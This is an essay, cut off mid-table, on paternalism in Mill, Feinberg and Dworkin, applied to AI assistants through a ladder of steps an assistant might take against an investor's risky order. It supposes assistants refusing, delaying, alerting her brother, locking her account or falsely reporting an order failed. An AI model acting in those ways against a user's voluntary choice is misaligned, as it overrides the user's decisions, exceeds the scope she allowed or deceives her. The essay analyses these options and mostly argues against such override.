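# Mill's unsafe bridge and soft paternalism: when an assistant may do more than warn

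## Paternalism, and what an assistant can do besides warn

Paternalism is interfering with someone without their consent, for their own good. Examples include laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets, rules that close a beach to swimmers when no lifeguard is there, and a doctor's decision to keep a bad diagnosis from a patient. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set the terms of the modern debate in *On Liberty* (1859), and the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg supplied much of its current vocabulary in the 1980s.

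The argument now extends to AI assistants, which advise users or carry out their instructions. Suppose a woman with no dependants tells an assistant with access to her brokerage account to sell everything and put the money into one small company. The assistant warns her that she could lose nearly all of it, and she says "go ahead". Nobody else stands to lose anything. May the assistant do more than warn her, and if so, what?

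Developers who have published rules for their assistants mostly say that an assistant should voice its concerns but leave the decision to the user. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude can express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity, or a risky personal venture, but should respect that the decision belongs to the person. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets an assistant push back politely when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. The specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from such documents, adds the reason that users, not the model, have to live with the consequences of decisions about users' lives.

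That answer is clear, but it does not settle what to do about a user who has misunderstood the warning, who is drunk, or who will be glad tomorrow that somebody stopped her. It also omits the steps between a warning and a refusal. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, criticizes existing approaches for treating safety and autonomy as a binary choice and leaving the strategies in between largely unspecified.

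### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose definitions most later writers start from, gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically toward another by doing something, or by omitting to do it, when

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the first person does it without the other's consent; and
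3. the first person does it only because he or she believes that it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

Suppose a husband hides his depressed wife's sleeping pills. The pills are hers, she has not agreed, and he wants to keep her safe, so his act meets all three conditions for paternalism. It would not be paternalism if she had asked him last week to put them out of her reach, because he would have her consent, or if he hid them only because a grandchild was coming to stay, because he would not be acting for her sake. The case is harder if the pills are his own. He still acts without her consent and for her sake, but she had no claim on his pills, so it is hard to say whether he has limited her liberty. Dworkin raises this case, with the spouses reversed, and leaves it open. An assistant that declines to help raises the same doubt,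 because the help it withholds is its own.

Acting without someone's consent includes acting without their knowledge, so an assistant that quietly left the riskiest funds off a list of options could meet the consent condition even though the user never objected. People can also consent well in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to hold their immediate actions to their longer-term goals, from a "technocratic imposition" of goals that someone else has chosen for them. An investor who had told her assistant in January to stop her from making impulsive trades would have authorized some resistance in June. The distinction alone does not settle the harder question of whether her June instruction cancels the January one.

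Dworkin himself asks whether the word "only" in the motive condition is too strong. A company may have its assistant refuse risky trades partly to protect customers and partly to avoid lawsuits. Read strictly, the definition would not count that refusal as paternalism, though the customer would notice no difference. The condition also refers to a belief, and whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed. The practical course is to look at the reason the developer gives for the rule. If that reason is the user's own good, the condition holds.

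Dworkin's earlier definition, from 1972, referred to the welfare of "the person being coerced". Few assistants can coerce anybody, so that wording would cover almost none of them. The newer definition covers lies and withheld information as well as force. It also suits what Dworkin calls broad paternalism, which includes the conduct of institutions and individuals, whereas narrow paternalism concerns only legal coercion by the state. Some arguments about narrow paternalism don't carry over well. For example, one objection to paternalistic laws is that the punishment may hurt people more than the conduct would have. That objection has no obvious counterpart when the interference is a question or a night's delay.

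All of this concerns self-regarding choices, meaning choices whose bad effects fall on the chooser alone. Hardly any choice leaves everyone else unaffected, so I include those whose effects on others are slight enough to set aside. If the investor had children who lived on the money, or if she wanted help with racing a car on a public road, the case for stepping in would rest on protecting other people and would need no theory of paternalism. Developers make a similar distinction. Askell and Carlsmith list consent among the factors that affect how much weight a harm should get, and their example is a user who wants information that could harm only that user.

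### Hard and soft, strong and weak

Soft paternalism, the view Feinberg holds, permits interference with self-harming conduct only when the choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. "Voluntary enough" means roughly that the person is informed, calm, competent and free from coercion to a degree that suits the stakes. Hard paternalism holds that others may sometimes override even an informed and competent adult's voluntary choice. In Mill's example, a stranger is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until it was clear that he knew about the damage, while a hard paternalist might go on holding him.

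The name "soft paternalism" misleads many readers. In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Begon describes it as a moderate form of *anti*-paternalism, because it protects an adult's voluntary choices whatever their consequences. A soft paternalist has no grounds for stopping the investor once satisfied that she understands the risk and is in a fit state to decide, even if her plan is terrible.

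A separate distinction between weak and strong paternalism concerns what the interference is supposed to correct. A weak paternalist will interfere with a person's means when those means are likely to defeat the person's own ends. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a man about to jump from a window. If he believes he will float gently to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him, because he is wrong about a fact. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may restrain him. Similarly, the investor might choose her one company because she wrongly believes the government insures its shares, or because she prefers a small chance of being rich to a modest income for life.

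Weak paternalism differs from soft paternalism. Suppose a driver cares more about safety than convenience and knows what seat belts do, but leaves his off because reaching for it is a bother. Weak paternalism permits making him buckle up because his means defeat his ends, but soft paternalism forbids it if his choice is still voluntary enough.

### Two senses of "soft"

A second, quite different use of "soft paternalism" comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. They advocate nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that change behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and so is enrolling employees in a pension plan that they can easily leave. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) quotes Sunstein's explanation that soft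 paternalism is the weaker kind because "it preserves freedom of choice".

So Feinberg's test concerns the chooser's state, while Sunstein's concerns the options a measure leaves open. The two can classify the same act in opposite ways. Seizing the stranger at the bridge removes his option of crossing, which makes it hard paternalism by Sunstein's test but soft by Feinberg's if he does not know the danger. Mandatory waiting periods, such as those several American states impose on gun buyers, are less clear-cut. Grossmann notes that they preserve every option and therefore pass Sunstein's test, as long as waiting burdens buyers less than a ban would. But they also delay buyers who decided long ago, so they do not fully count as soft by Feinberg's test.

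Dworkin doubts that most nudging is paternalism. A warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and he suggests that Thaler and Sunstein could just as well use the word "benevolence". Begon reports that some writers use "soft" for helping people to reach goals they have set themselves, which Dworkin calls *weak* paternalism. In the dispute over Mill's bridge, "soft" has Feinberg's sense.

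### The steps open to an assistant

Between saying nothing and stopping the user outright there is a good deal of room. In rough order of force, and with the investor's instruction as the example, an assistant could:

1. Inform: it reports that the company has lost money in each of the past five years.
2. Warn: it says that she could lose nearly everything, and advises against the purchase.
3. Ask for confirmation: it places the order only after she repeats the instruction.
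4. Delay: it holds the order until the next morning.
5. Decline: it tells her that it will not place the order, which she can still place herself.
6. Tell a third party: it writes to her brother about the plan.
7. Block or reverse: it locks the account, or sells the shares again after she has bought them.

OpenAI gives worked examples for several of these. If a live video shows the user working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the assistant should say so, but it should keep quiet about a pan on a lit stove until there is smoke. Asked to unsubscribe the user from unread newsletters and delete old promotional email, it should offer to show a list first and to archive the messages so the user can recover them. It should decline to describe painless methods of suicide and offer support and crisis lines. When a user is frightened by someone lingering outside the house, OpenAI labels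 it "Overstepping" for the assistant to announce that it is contacting the police. The assistant also may not exceed the scope of action agreed with the user, even when that seems to be in the user's best interest. This would rule out locking the investor's account unless she had allowed for it.

The email example shows why the complaint in *Adaptive Capitulation* is still partly right. In that example, the assistant asks for confirmation in case it deletes something the user wanted to keep. The investor's instruction is clear, so asking her again would test whether she means it on reflection. A rule written for the first purpose gives no guidance on when to ask for the second.

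ChatGPT can already alert a third party. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature in May that lets an adult user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message without any transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time. Because the user signed up for the alert, it is arguably not paternalism by Dworkin's definition. But an alert that relies on prior consent protects only those who have given it, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

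The order of the list is approximate, because how forceful a step is depends on what else the user can do. A refusal delays the investor by a minute if she can place the order on her phone. A delay past a deadline has the same effect as a block. Writing to her brother doesn't interfere with the purchase, but it exposes her private affairs.

An experiment by Grossmann gives some reason to doubt that gentler steps would replace harsher ones. Survey respondents, from a panel representative of the US population, made rules for a stranger who had to decide how many of 25 boxes to open. Each box was worth $20, but one, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings if opened. Every respondent could cap the number of boxes, and one group could also make the stranger wait a day before deciding. Respondents who could impose the delay did not set a looser cap. Those who did impose it added it to a cap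 much the same as the one set by those who did not. The experiment tested people making rules for other people, so it is only suggestive for AI, but a developer who gives an assistant the power to delay should not assume that it will then refuse less often.

Honesty matters at every step. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. An assistant that exaggerated the risk to frighten the investor would therefore be interfering with her, even though it appeared only to warn her. One that falsely told her that her order had failed would be blocking her by deceit. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be open when it declines. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it is not helping, and it should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

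### Four positions

Four views compete over how far down the list an assistant may go.

- Mill would have others warn an adult who faces only a danger, and use force only when there is no time for the warning.
- Feinberg's soft paternalism allows interference only with choices that are not voluntary enough, or briefly to find out whether they are.
- Hard antipaternalism holds that a competent adult's uncoerced choice must stand even when it is mistaken or careless.
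- Hard paternalism holds that others may sometimes override even an informed, competent adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good.

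## Mill: stop the traveller only when there is no time to warn

In *On Liberty*, Mill rarely permits stopping a person for his own good. His general rule is that people may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him, plead with him or try to persuade him, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for refusing.

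The bridge appears in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, in a discussion of poisons. Mill is asking how far the authorities may go to prevent crimes and accidents, and the bridge is his example of an accident. In the first of his two sentences about it, he permits an onlooker to seize the traveller. In the second, which short accounts often leave out, he rules out force in most similar cases.

### When an onlooker may seize him

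Mill imagines a person trying to cross a bridge that "had been ascertained to be unsafe", with no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone who sees him, public officer or not, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one desires and he does not desire to fall into the river.

The word "ascertained" sets a standard of evidence, which is that somebody has checked the bridge. An onlooker who merely thinks the planks look old has no right to grab anyone. Mabsout (2021), in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist*, also reads the passage as allowing the authorities only to warn the walker if they are unsure whether the bridge is unsafe.

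"Unsafe" is ambiguous, though. If an engineer established beyond doubt that one person in ten would fall through, the bridge would be ascertained to be unsafe, but we still wouldn't know whether any particular person would fall. In his next sentence, Mill turns to cases where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger", so the first sentence must be about a bridge that will give way. The onlooker needs to know that it is damaged and that it will not hold this man.

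If there is time to shout a warning, a bystander must do that instead of stopping the traveller. Mill mentions only time, but the same reasoning covers a traveller who is deaf or does not speak the bystander's language. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, describes the case as one in which nobody can warn the person effectively, and compares it to pushing a pedestrian out of the path of a fast truck the pedestrian has not seen.

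The lack of time also limits how long the seizure may last. Once the traveller is standing on the bank and listening, the onlooker can warn him and no longer has a reason to hold him. Mill does not say this outright, but his readers usually infer it. Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* (2012), holds that if the person still chooses to cross after a warning, others must respect the decision. Feinberg takes up the further problem of a traveller who hears the warning but does not believe it.

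An AI assistant will seldom lack time to warn its user. When the investor who wants to put everything into one company sends an instruction, the assistant can reply before it places the order. A closer parallel to Mill's bridge would be an assistant that watches through a live camera as its user reaches for a bare wire. It could not hold the user back, but it could cut the power if it controlled the supply.

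Finally, Mill's argument applies only if the traveller does not want to fall. Onlookers can nearly always presume this, but not of a stuntwoman with a rope and a rescue boat, or of someone who has come to the bridge to die. The argument does not justify seizing either of them, since both would be doing what they desire. If despair has left the second person unable to reflect, one of Mill's exceptions would apply, but the reason for stopping them would then be their state of mind, not the condition of the bridge.

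### When there is only a danger

When a fall is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should therefore warn him and let him go on. A midwife hurrying to a difficult birth may have good reason to accept a one-in-ten chance of falling. A tourist who wants a photograph probably has less reason, but an onlooker cannot tell how much the photograph matters to him.

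Mill does not explain why certainty should make so much difference. Some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that reaching the far bank is worth *B* to the traveller, that a fall would cost him *L*, and that *p* is the probability of falling. Crossing is worthwhile for him if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 1, the left side is zero. The traveller will not reach the far bank, so no reason for wanting to get there can justify the attempt. An onlooker can work this out without knowing anything about him except that he does not want to fall. If *p* is one in ten, crossing is worthwhile whenever *B* is more than a ninth of *L*. The onlooker may know *p* better than he does, but she does not know *B* or *L*.

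But very little is certain. If *p* is 99 in 100, the traveller would have to value the far bank 99 times as much as he dreads the fall. That is possible, for instance if his child is on the other side, but an onlooker with no time to ask could fairly presume against it. Mill does not say how likely the harm must be to count as close enough to certain.

The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter from the philosopher C. L. Ten's book *Mill on Liberty* (1980), defends Mill against the complaint that some risks are plainly not worth running. People who favour compulsory seat belts often accept that mountaineers may risk their lives, because they think climbing is worth the risk and driving unbuckled is not. Ten replies that this comparison reflects the observer's own tastes. We credit climbers with large benefits because we admire them, and we tend to assume that people get little out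 of activities we disapprove of. This is a good reply to outsiders who are guessing at someone's motives, but it is weaker when the driver himself admits that he is being lazy and would be better off buckled.

The investor faces a danger in Mill's sense. An assistant may well know the odds better than she does, but it doesn't know what a small chance of being rich is worth to her. Mill would have it warn her and then let her decide.

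Mill's two sentences do not clearly cover a traveller who faces only a danger, not a certainty, of harm and whom nobody has time to warn. Read literally, the second sentence forbids seizing him. But Mill's reason is that the traveller must weigh the risk himself, and a man who does not know the bridge is damaged has not weighed that risk. Ten's account supports the rescuer, because it holds that the traveller's ignorance justifies temporarily restricting his freedom.

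"Only warned" also leaves room for persuasion. Mill says that others may offer a person considerations to aid his judgment and exhortations to strengthen his will, and may even press these on him uninvited. He thinks people should tell one another of their faults much more freely than good manners permit. An assistant following Mill could therefore argue with the investor, repeat itself and ask her to think again, but it could not threaten her with a penalty for going ahead, such as worse service.

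In a parenthesis, Mill makes exceptions to this rule for a child, a delirious person, and anyone in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". Others may forcibly stop such people even when harm is possible but not certain. Delirium and excitement are temporary, so an exception can apply to an ordinary adult for an afternoon or for ten minutes.

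It is hard to say how far these exceptions reach. Few people have the "full use" of their judgment all day. Mabsout cites research by Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), who found that sexually aroused people will take risks they would otherwise avoid, and thinks Mill would have accepted limits on liberty in the heat of the moment. Elsewhere, however, Mill requires much less. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* (2025), points to a passage in which a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience" is enough to make a person's own way of living the best one for him.

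Mill was also wary of treating an odd choice as evidence of an unsound mind. Szerletics recounts Mill's complaint that courts deciding whether someone was fit to manage his affairs would pry into his daily life and present anything unusual to the jury as proof of insanity. An assistant might reasonably wonder about the investor's state of mind if she sent a string of frantic messages at three in the morning, but on Mill's view her wish to buy one risky share would not by itself justify the same doubt.

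### The argument from desire

Mill's reason for allowing the seizure comes to this:

1. Liberty consists in doing what one desires.
2. The traveller does not desire to fall into the river.
3. If he goes on, he will fall.
4. Therefore, seizing him and turning him back does not really infringe his liberty.

Mill's argument needs the third premise, though he leaves it unstated. Even with that premise, the conclusion does not follow. The traveller is walking towards the bridge because he desires to cross it. The onlooker stops him, so by the first premise the traveller has lost some liberty.

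To repair the argument, we have to describe the traveller's desire more exactly. He wants to reach the far bank, and he wants to use this bridge because he believes it will take him there. He would drop the plan if he knew the bridge was unsafe. So the onlooker who stops him frustrates only a desire that rests on a mistake.

The repaired argument works for the bridge, but it would also justify stopping almost any imprudent act. A smoker does not want lung cancer, a gambler does not want to lose, and an investor does not want to be poor. If all that matters is whether a person wants the bad outcome, then anyone who stops her can claim to be giving her what she wants.

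Some philosophers have defended something close to this. The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who published his theory of the state forty years after *On Liberty*, distinguished a person's "actual" will from their "real" will. According to the encyclopedia article *Bosanquet, Bernard*, the actual will is what we desire at a given moment, while the real will is for what would wholly satisfy us. Bosanquet held that the state's laws are morally justified because they reinforce the real will. A government could use this idea to present a ban on gambling as help for gamblers. Critics noticed the connection with Mill. *On Liberty and the Real Will* (1970), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, opens with the bridge sentence and later cites Bosanquet.

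Mill has good answers to this. His argument from desire applies only where harm is certain, and the smoker and the gambler face only a risk of harm. It also applies only while nobody can warn the person. Once a person knows the facts, Mill takes his voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. Bosanquet's real will, by contrast, can differ from what a person says he wants no matter how often others warn him.

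Mill also denies that others may compel a person because they think it would make him happier or would be wise. The person himself is "the final judge", and Mill thinks any mistakes he makes against advice do less harm than letting others force him to do what they consider good for him. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, Mill expects it to do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". The presumption that people do not want to fall off bridges is about as safe as such presumptions get, and much safer than the presumption that investors do not want to stake everything on one company.

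These limits stop Mill's argument from justifying interference with every imprudent act. But he has to take them from other parts of his theory, because defining liberty as doing what one desires does not supply them. It seems better to admit, as Ten does, that the onlooker briefly restricts the traveller's liberty, and to justify this by the traveller's ignorance. Ten's view also gives a clear answer if the traveller turns out to be angry. The onlooker was still right to seize him, provided that she did not know he would object, but she would be wrong to interfere any further.

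By Dworkin's three conditions, the seizure is paternalism, because the onlooker interferes with the traveller, without his consent, for his sake. But Mabsout reports the philosopher Danny Scoccia's view that paternalists must override or ignore a person's goals or wishes, so saving someone from a fall he does not want would not count. On both views the rescuer may act, so the label hardly matters for the bridge, but it matters more when someone writes a general rule. A developer who adopted Mill's wording could tell itself that blocking an order took away none of the investor's liberty, since she never wanted to lose her money, and that the block therefore needed no further defence.

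### Poison labels, the poison register and the slavery contract

Mill uses the bridge example to decide what the state may do about poisons. It may require a label saying that the drug is dangerous, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Like the bridge argument, this appeals to a desire the buyer has not expressed, but it relies on that desire much less because the buyer can still take the bottle home. Mill's claim does not hold for all information. Some patients prefer not to hear their chances of survival, and a smoker who has read the same warning many times may wish not to see it again. Still, it is hard to imagine a buyer who would rather not know that a bottle contains poison.

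Mill opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison, because this would make it always expensive and sometimes impossible for legitimate buyers to get. He also objects to taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to obtain, which he says differs "only in degree" from banning it. So Mill does not regard an obstacle as harmless merely because some people can get past it. Anyone who cites him to justify making a user wait or go through several extra screens would have to answer this objection.

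Mill accepts a register of poison sales. The law might require the seller to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact type and amount of poison sold. It might also require the seller to ask what the buyer wanted it for and write down the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, a third person might have to be present. Mill borrows the idea from the formalities that make a contract valid, such as signatures and witnesses, which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence".

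Mill proposes the register to make it harder for poisoners to escape detection, and he says nothing about protecting buyers from themselves. Cohen-Almagor therefore seems mistaken in treating it as another case of soft paternalism, with reasoning similar to that of the bridge. Mabsout allows that the register may be a primitive nudge, but denies that it is soft paternalism. This matters for AI assistants because asking a user why she wants something resembles the seller's question, and telling somebody else about it resembles the third person's presence. Mill supports these precautions where a buyer might poison another person, but that is no precedent for using them on someone who could harm only herself.

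The hardest of the companion cases is a contract in which a person sells himself as a slave. Mill thinks the law is right to treat it as void, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". We leave people's voluntary acts alone out of regard for their liberty, Mill argues, but this person gives up all his future liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone. Nor does his remaining a slave show that the life suits him, because he is no longer free to leave.

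The traveller at the bridge does not know what is about to happen to him. The man who sells himself may know perfectly well. Mill's readers have dealt with this in different ways:

- Hausman accepts that Mill is approving of paternalistic coercion here. The rule limits a person's present freedom in order to protect his future freedom.
- Cohen-Almagor suggests that Mill implicitly assumed that nobody who chose slavery could be rational enough to take full responsibility for his future. That would bring the case close to the bridge. But Mill describes the choice as voluntary, and it would be odd for him to infer incapacity from the choice itself when he objected to courts doing just that.
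- Ten points out that refusing to enforce a contract differs from forbidding people to live by it. If the slave later wants to leave, a court that upheld the contract would be helping his owner to harm him against his will. Ten would let a person remain a slave for life by choice, and would enforce a limited form of servitude that came up for renewal at frequent intervals.

Ten offers this argument on Mill's behalf, but Mill gives a different one. Ten's argument fits what Mill says about the law, which is only that the contract is void, and it explains how Mill can accept the many ordinary contracts in which people give up some of their freedom.

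Mill adds that his reasons for not enforcing a contract to sell oneself into slavery have a "far wider application", though he thinks the necessities of life limit it. Mabsout notes that one could extend them to suicide and to drug use that destroys a person's ability to make reasoned choices. If they applied to every act that might end a person's freedom, they would contradict the second half of the bridge passage, where Mill lets the traveller risk drowning, which would also end all his future choices. Perhaps the difference is again certainty, since selling oneself into slavery is sure to end one's freedom and the crossing may do the traveller no harm. But Mill's principles still conflict when someone knowingly chooses a certain and permanent loss, because his respect for voluntary choice supports letting her proceed and his argument about slavery supports stopping her.

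The slavery case also bears on the investor who told her assistant in January to block her impulsive trades and then, in June, orders it to make one. Cohen-Almagor reports that Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, treats people as the best judges of their own affairs except when they try to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. This exception is a reason not to let the January instruction bind her for good. It is a weaker objection if she could cancel the instruction with a few days' notice.

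### What kind of paternalist was Mill?

On the most common reading, Mill is a soft paternalist in Feinberg's sense. Szerletics calls this the "orthodox view" and finds support for it in the bridge example, in the exceptions for people who cannot reflect, and in Mill's statement that his principle applies only to people whose faculties are mature. Ten also reads Mill this way, but uses "weak paternalism", Feinberg's earlier term for soft paternalism.

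On a stricter reading, Mill meant to rule out paternalism altogether. Turner (2020), in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, describes his principle as having no exceptions, and Richard Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) calls Feinberg's version a severe hedging of the absolute ban Mill intended. If seizing the traveller does not infringe his liberty, the bridge is not an exception to the ban, which leaves only the slavery contract. But this reading depends on the argument from desire, the weakest part of the passage. Its defenders also have to explain, as Turner points out, how a utilitarian who recognized no absolutes apart from utility could hold an absolute rule about liberty.

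Hausman counts both the bridge and the slavery contract as exceptions, and warns against looking for a theory of paternalism in *On Liberty*. The word "paternalism" did not yet exist, and Mill was writing about coercion. He had little to say about non-coercive measures such as posting a warning.

Mabsout also calls Mill a soft paternalist, but mostly uses the word in Sunstein's sense, for measures that cost people little and leave their options open. Mabsout finds five exceptions to Mill's principle. Others may

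1. advise and persuade a person;
2. penalize conduct that harms people who depend on him;
3. interfere with people who cannot reflect, and in societies where free discussion has not developed;
4. seize someone who is unaware of a danger when there is no time to warn him; and
5. prevent acts that would end his future freedom.

The first two are not really exceptions to Mill's ban on coercing people for their own good. The first is persuasion, which is not coercion, and the second concerns harm to others. Mabsout is more convincing on the narrower claim that Mill would not have objected to many of the measures Sunstein favours, such as warnings.

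Cohen-Almagor finds a gap between Mill's principle and his examples, and calls his paternalism "elastic" because it is soft in the bridge case but hard on marriage and divorce. *On Liberty* gives this reading little support. Mill defends laws that forbid couples to marry unless they can support a family, but his stated reason is the harm to their children and to other workers, whose wages would fall. On divorce, Cohen-Almagor relies on another scholar's report of a letter in which Mill approved of social pressure against couples who part by mutual consent. But in *On Liberty*, Mill says that duties to a spouse and children should make little difference to the legal freedom to end a marriage.

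Szerletics thinks it quite possible that Mill had no coherent position, and that scholars supplied one because they expect great writers to be consistent. The inconsistencies grow when Mill's other works are included, since some of them favour a good deal of intervention. Szerletics also doubts that Mill would have allowed unlimited paternalism even towards people who could not decide for themselves. In his journalism, Mill condemned the "capricious tyranny" that insane paupers suffered, and complained that when people in madhouses stated plain facts, others could take them for delusions. Szerletics admits that conclusions about Mill's view of mental capacity are partly speculative, but the evidence suggests Mill thought that a person who could not make a decision was still entitled to be heard.

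The soft reading fits the bridge passage best when the passage is taken alone, but Mill permits less than Feinberg does. Cohen-Almagor credits Mill with allowing temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary, but that is Feinberg's formula and does not appear in the passage. Mill lets an onlooker seize a man when there is no time to tell him that the bridge is unsafe. He does not say that she may hold an adult who already knows about the danger while she finds out whether he is in a fit state to decide.

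## Feinberg: interfere only with choices that are not voluntary enough

Feinberg would let the onlooker hold back even a man who knows the bridge is unsafe, if she needs time to find out whether he is fit to decide.

Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, offered soft paternalism as a way to reconcile two of his views. He thought that a state which treated adults as children would in time make them childish, but he also found many apparently paternalistic laws reasonable, such as prescription requirements for some medicines. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, developed soft paternalism at book length and revised it in several places. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), by a philosopher who once accepted Feinberg's case and now has doubts, still calls it the most thorough critique of legal paternalism by any liberal philosopher.

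### Degrees of voluntariness

For Feinberg, voluntariness is a scale. At the bottom are movements that are hardly choices at all, as when an explosion sends someone reeling, and acts that rest on a complete mistake about what one is doing. At the top is a competent adult who is calm, knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure. Several things can lower a choice on this scale:

- Incapacity: the chooser is a small child, or has a severe mental illness or disability.
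- Coercion: a gunman, a natural danger or a much stronger bargainer leaves the chooser with only bad options.
- Manipulation: someone has used hypnosis or subliminal suggestion.
- Ignorance or mistake: the chooser is wrong about the facts, the likely consequences or the alternatives.
- Inner compulsion: the choice comes from a neurotic obsession or fear.
- Temporary distortion: the chooser is drunk, exhausted, enraged, depressed, in pain, in a hurry or acting on impulse.

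Few choices are free of all these factors, and Feinberg does not require them to be. Some of the factors are harmless in the right setting. A bad headache may be a reason to put off signing a contract, but not to doubt someone's wish for an aspirin. Judges at a diving contest have about a minute to decide, but nobody thinks their scores are involuntary. In 1971 Feinberg required something close to what Aristotle called deliberate choice. He later dropped this standard because so few risky choices would meet it that soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism.

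Pressure that falls well short of a threat can still make a choice not voluntary enough. Steve Lewis, a stuntman on the American television programme *That's Incredible*, had agreed to leap over two cars travelling at a hundred miles an hour. When the cameras rolled, he lost his nerve and asked to postpone the stunt. According to Lewis, the director screamed at him to jump because the crew had a plane to catch. Lewis jumped, and surgeons later had to amputate his foot. Feinberg thinks the shouting, Lewis's fear and the prospect of losing his fee and reputation made it unreasonably hard for him to refuse. A bystander could rightly have held up the filming and urged him to think again. If Lewis had reconsidered and still wanted to jump, the bystander would have had to step aside.

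Low voluntariness does not always justify interference. A mountaineer whose cabin is on fire may have only one way out, on skis down a steep slope through burning trees. He has hardly any choice, but anyone who held him back for that reason would kill him. There is also no need to stop a drunk man from ordering a ham sandwich, because the order is harmless.

### Arsenic on the eggs

Feinberg's clearest case of an involuntary choice is a diner who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is table salt. His act is voluntary if described only as shaking out a powder he believes to be salt, but completely involuntary under the fuller description of poisoning himself. Nobody can prevent the poisoning without interrupting the seasoning, and Feinberg uses the fuller description to decide whether the act is voluntary.

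This is a better basis for interference than Mill's argument from desire, which could justify stopping any smoker who did not want cancer. A smoker who knows what tobacco can do has chosen to risk cancer, even though she hopes to avoid it, whereas the diner has not chosen to take any risk.

Ignorance makes a choice less voluntary only if it leads someone to take a different risk from the one they meant to take. Suppose a man takes his iceboat across a lake, believing the ice has one chance in a hundred of breaking, when the true figure is ninety-nine in a hundred. He isn't taking the risk he chose. Another man knows it is April and the ice may be thin, and he knows he has no idea how thin. Feinberg is inclined to call his choice voluntary enough, because his own ignorance is part of the risk he has accepted. Someone who knew more about the ice could stop him only to tell him about it. Likewise,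 the investor can choose voluntarily without an accurate forecast of her company's share price, as long as she knows that nobody has one.

Nearly everyone agrees that we may protect a person from other people's choices. Feinberg argues from cases like the arsenic one that a person's own nonvoluntary choices are "no less foreign" to him, because they do not come from his will either. If a normally calm man who has been experimenting with drugs suddenly seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat, the people who stop him are defending him against something other than himself.

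Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls this an exaggeration. People sometimes act voluntarily against their settled values, and a liking for impetuous decisions may itself be a settled trait. I think Arneson is right. The claim fits the arsenic case, where nobody chose to eat arsenic, but an angry man's resignation letter is usually his own choice, even if a poor one. Feinberg could rely on the weaker claim that others have less reason to let a person carry out a plan if he would drop it on learning the facts or sobering up.

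### Five considerations for judging a risk

Many people would call the investor's plan unreasonable. To say what that means, Feinberg borrows five considerations from a 1915 article on negligence by Henry Terry:

1. how probable the harm is;
2. how serious it would be;
3. how probable it is that the risky act will achieve its goal;
4. how important the goal is to the person; and
5. how necessary the risk is, given any safer ways of reaching the same goal.

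Taking a risk is more reasonable when the possible harm is less likely or less serious, when the goal is more important or more likely to be achieved, and when there is no safer way to achieve it.

Imagine that the investor is 35, with a steady job and $200,000 in savings. The company has one chance in two of failing, and if it fails she will lose nearly everything. That would be a serious loss, but unlike a woman of 64, she has thirty working years to save again. She also has about one chance in fifty of becoming rich. Spreading her money across similar companies would be safer but much less likely to make her rich, so if wealth is her goal, the risk is partly necessary. These facts don't show how much she wants to be rich.

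An assistant can estimate the probabilities and look for alternatives, but it cannot work out from market data what wealth is worth to her. Feinberg calls the importance of the goal the "intimately personal factor", and doubts that even the chooser can always calculate it. A climber, for example, may want to reach the top of Everest enough to accept the risk.

### Why an unreasonable risk is not enough

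Hard and soft paternalists agree about most risks but disagree about those that are both unreasonable and voluntary. The examples below are Feinberg's, although he puts a question mark beside smoking.

| | Voluntary enough | Not voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable risk | Crossing a street: neither view permits interference | Walking home while drunk: neither view permits interference |
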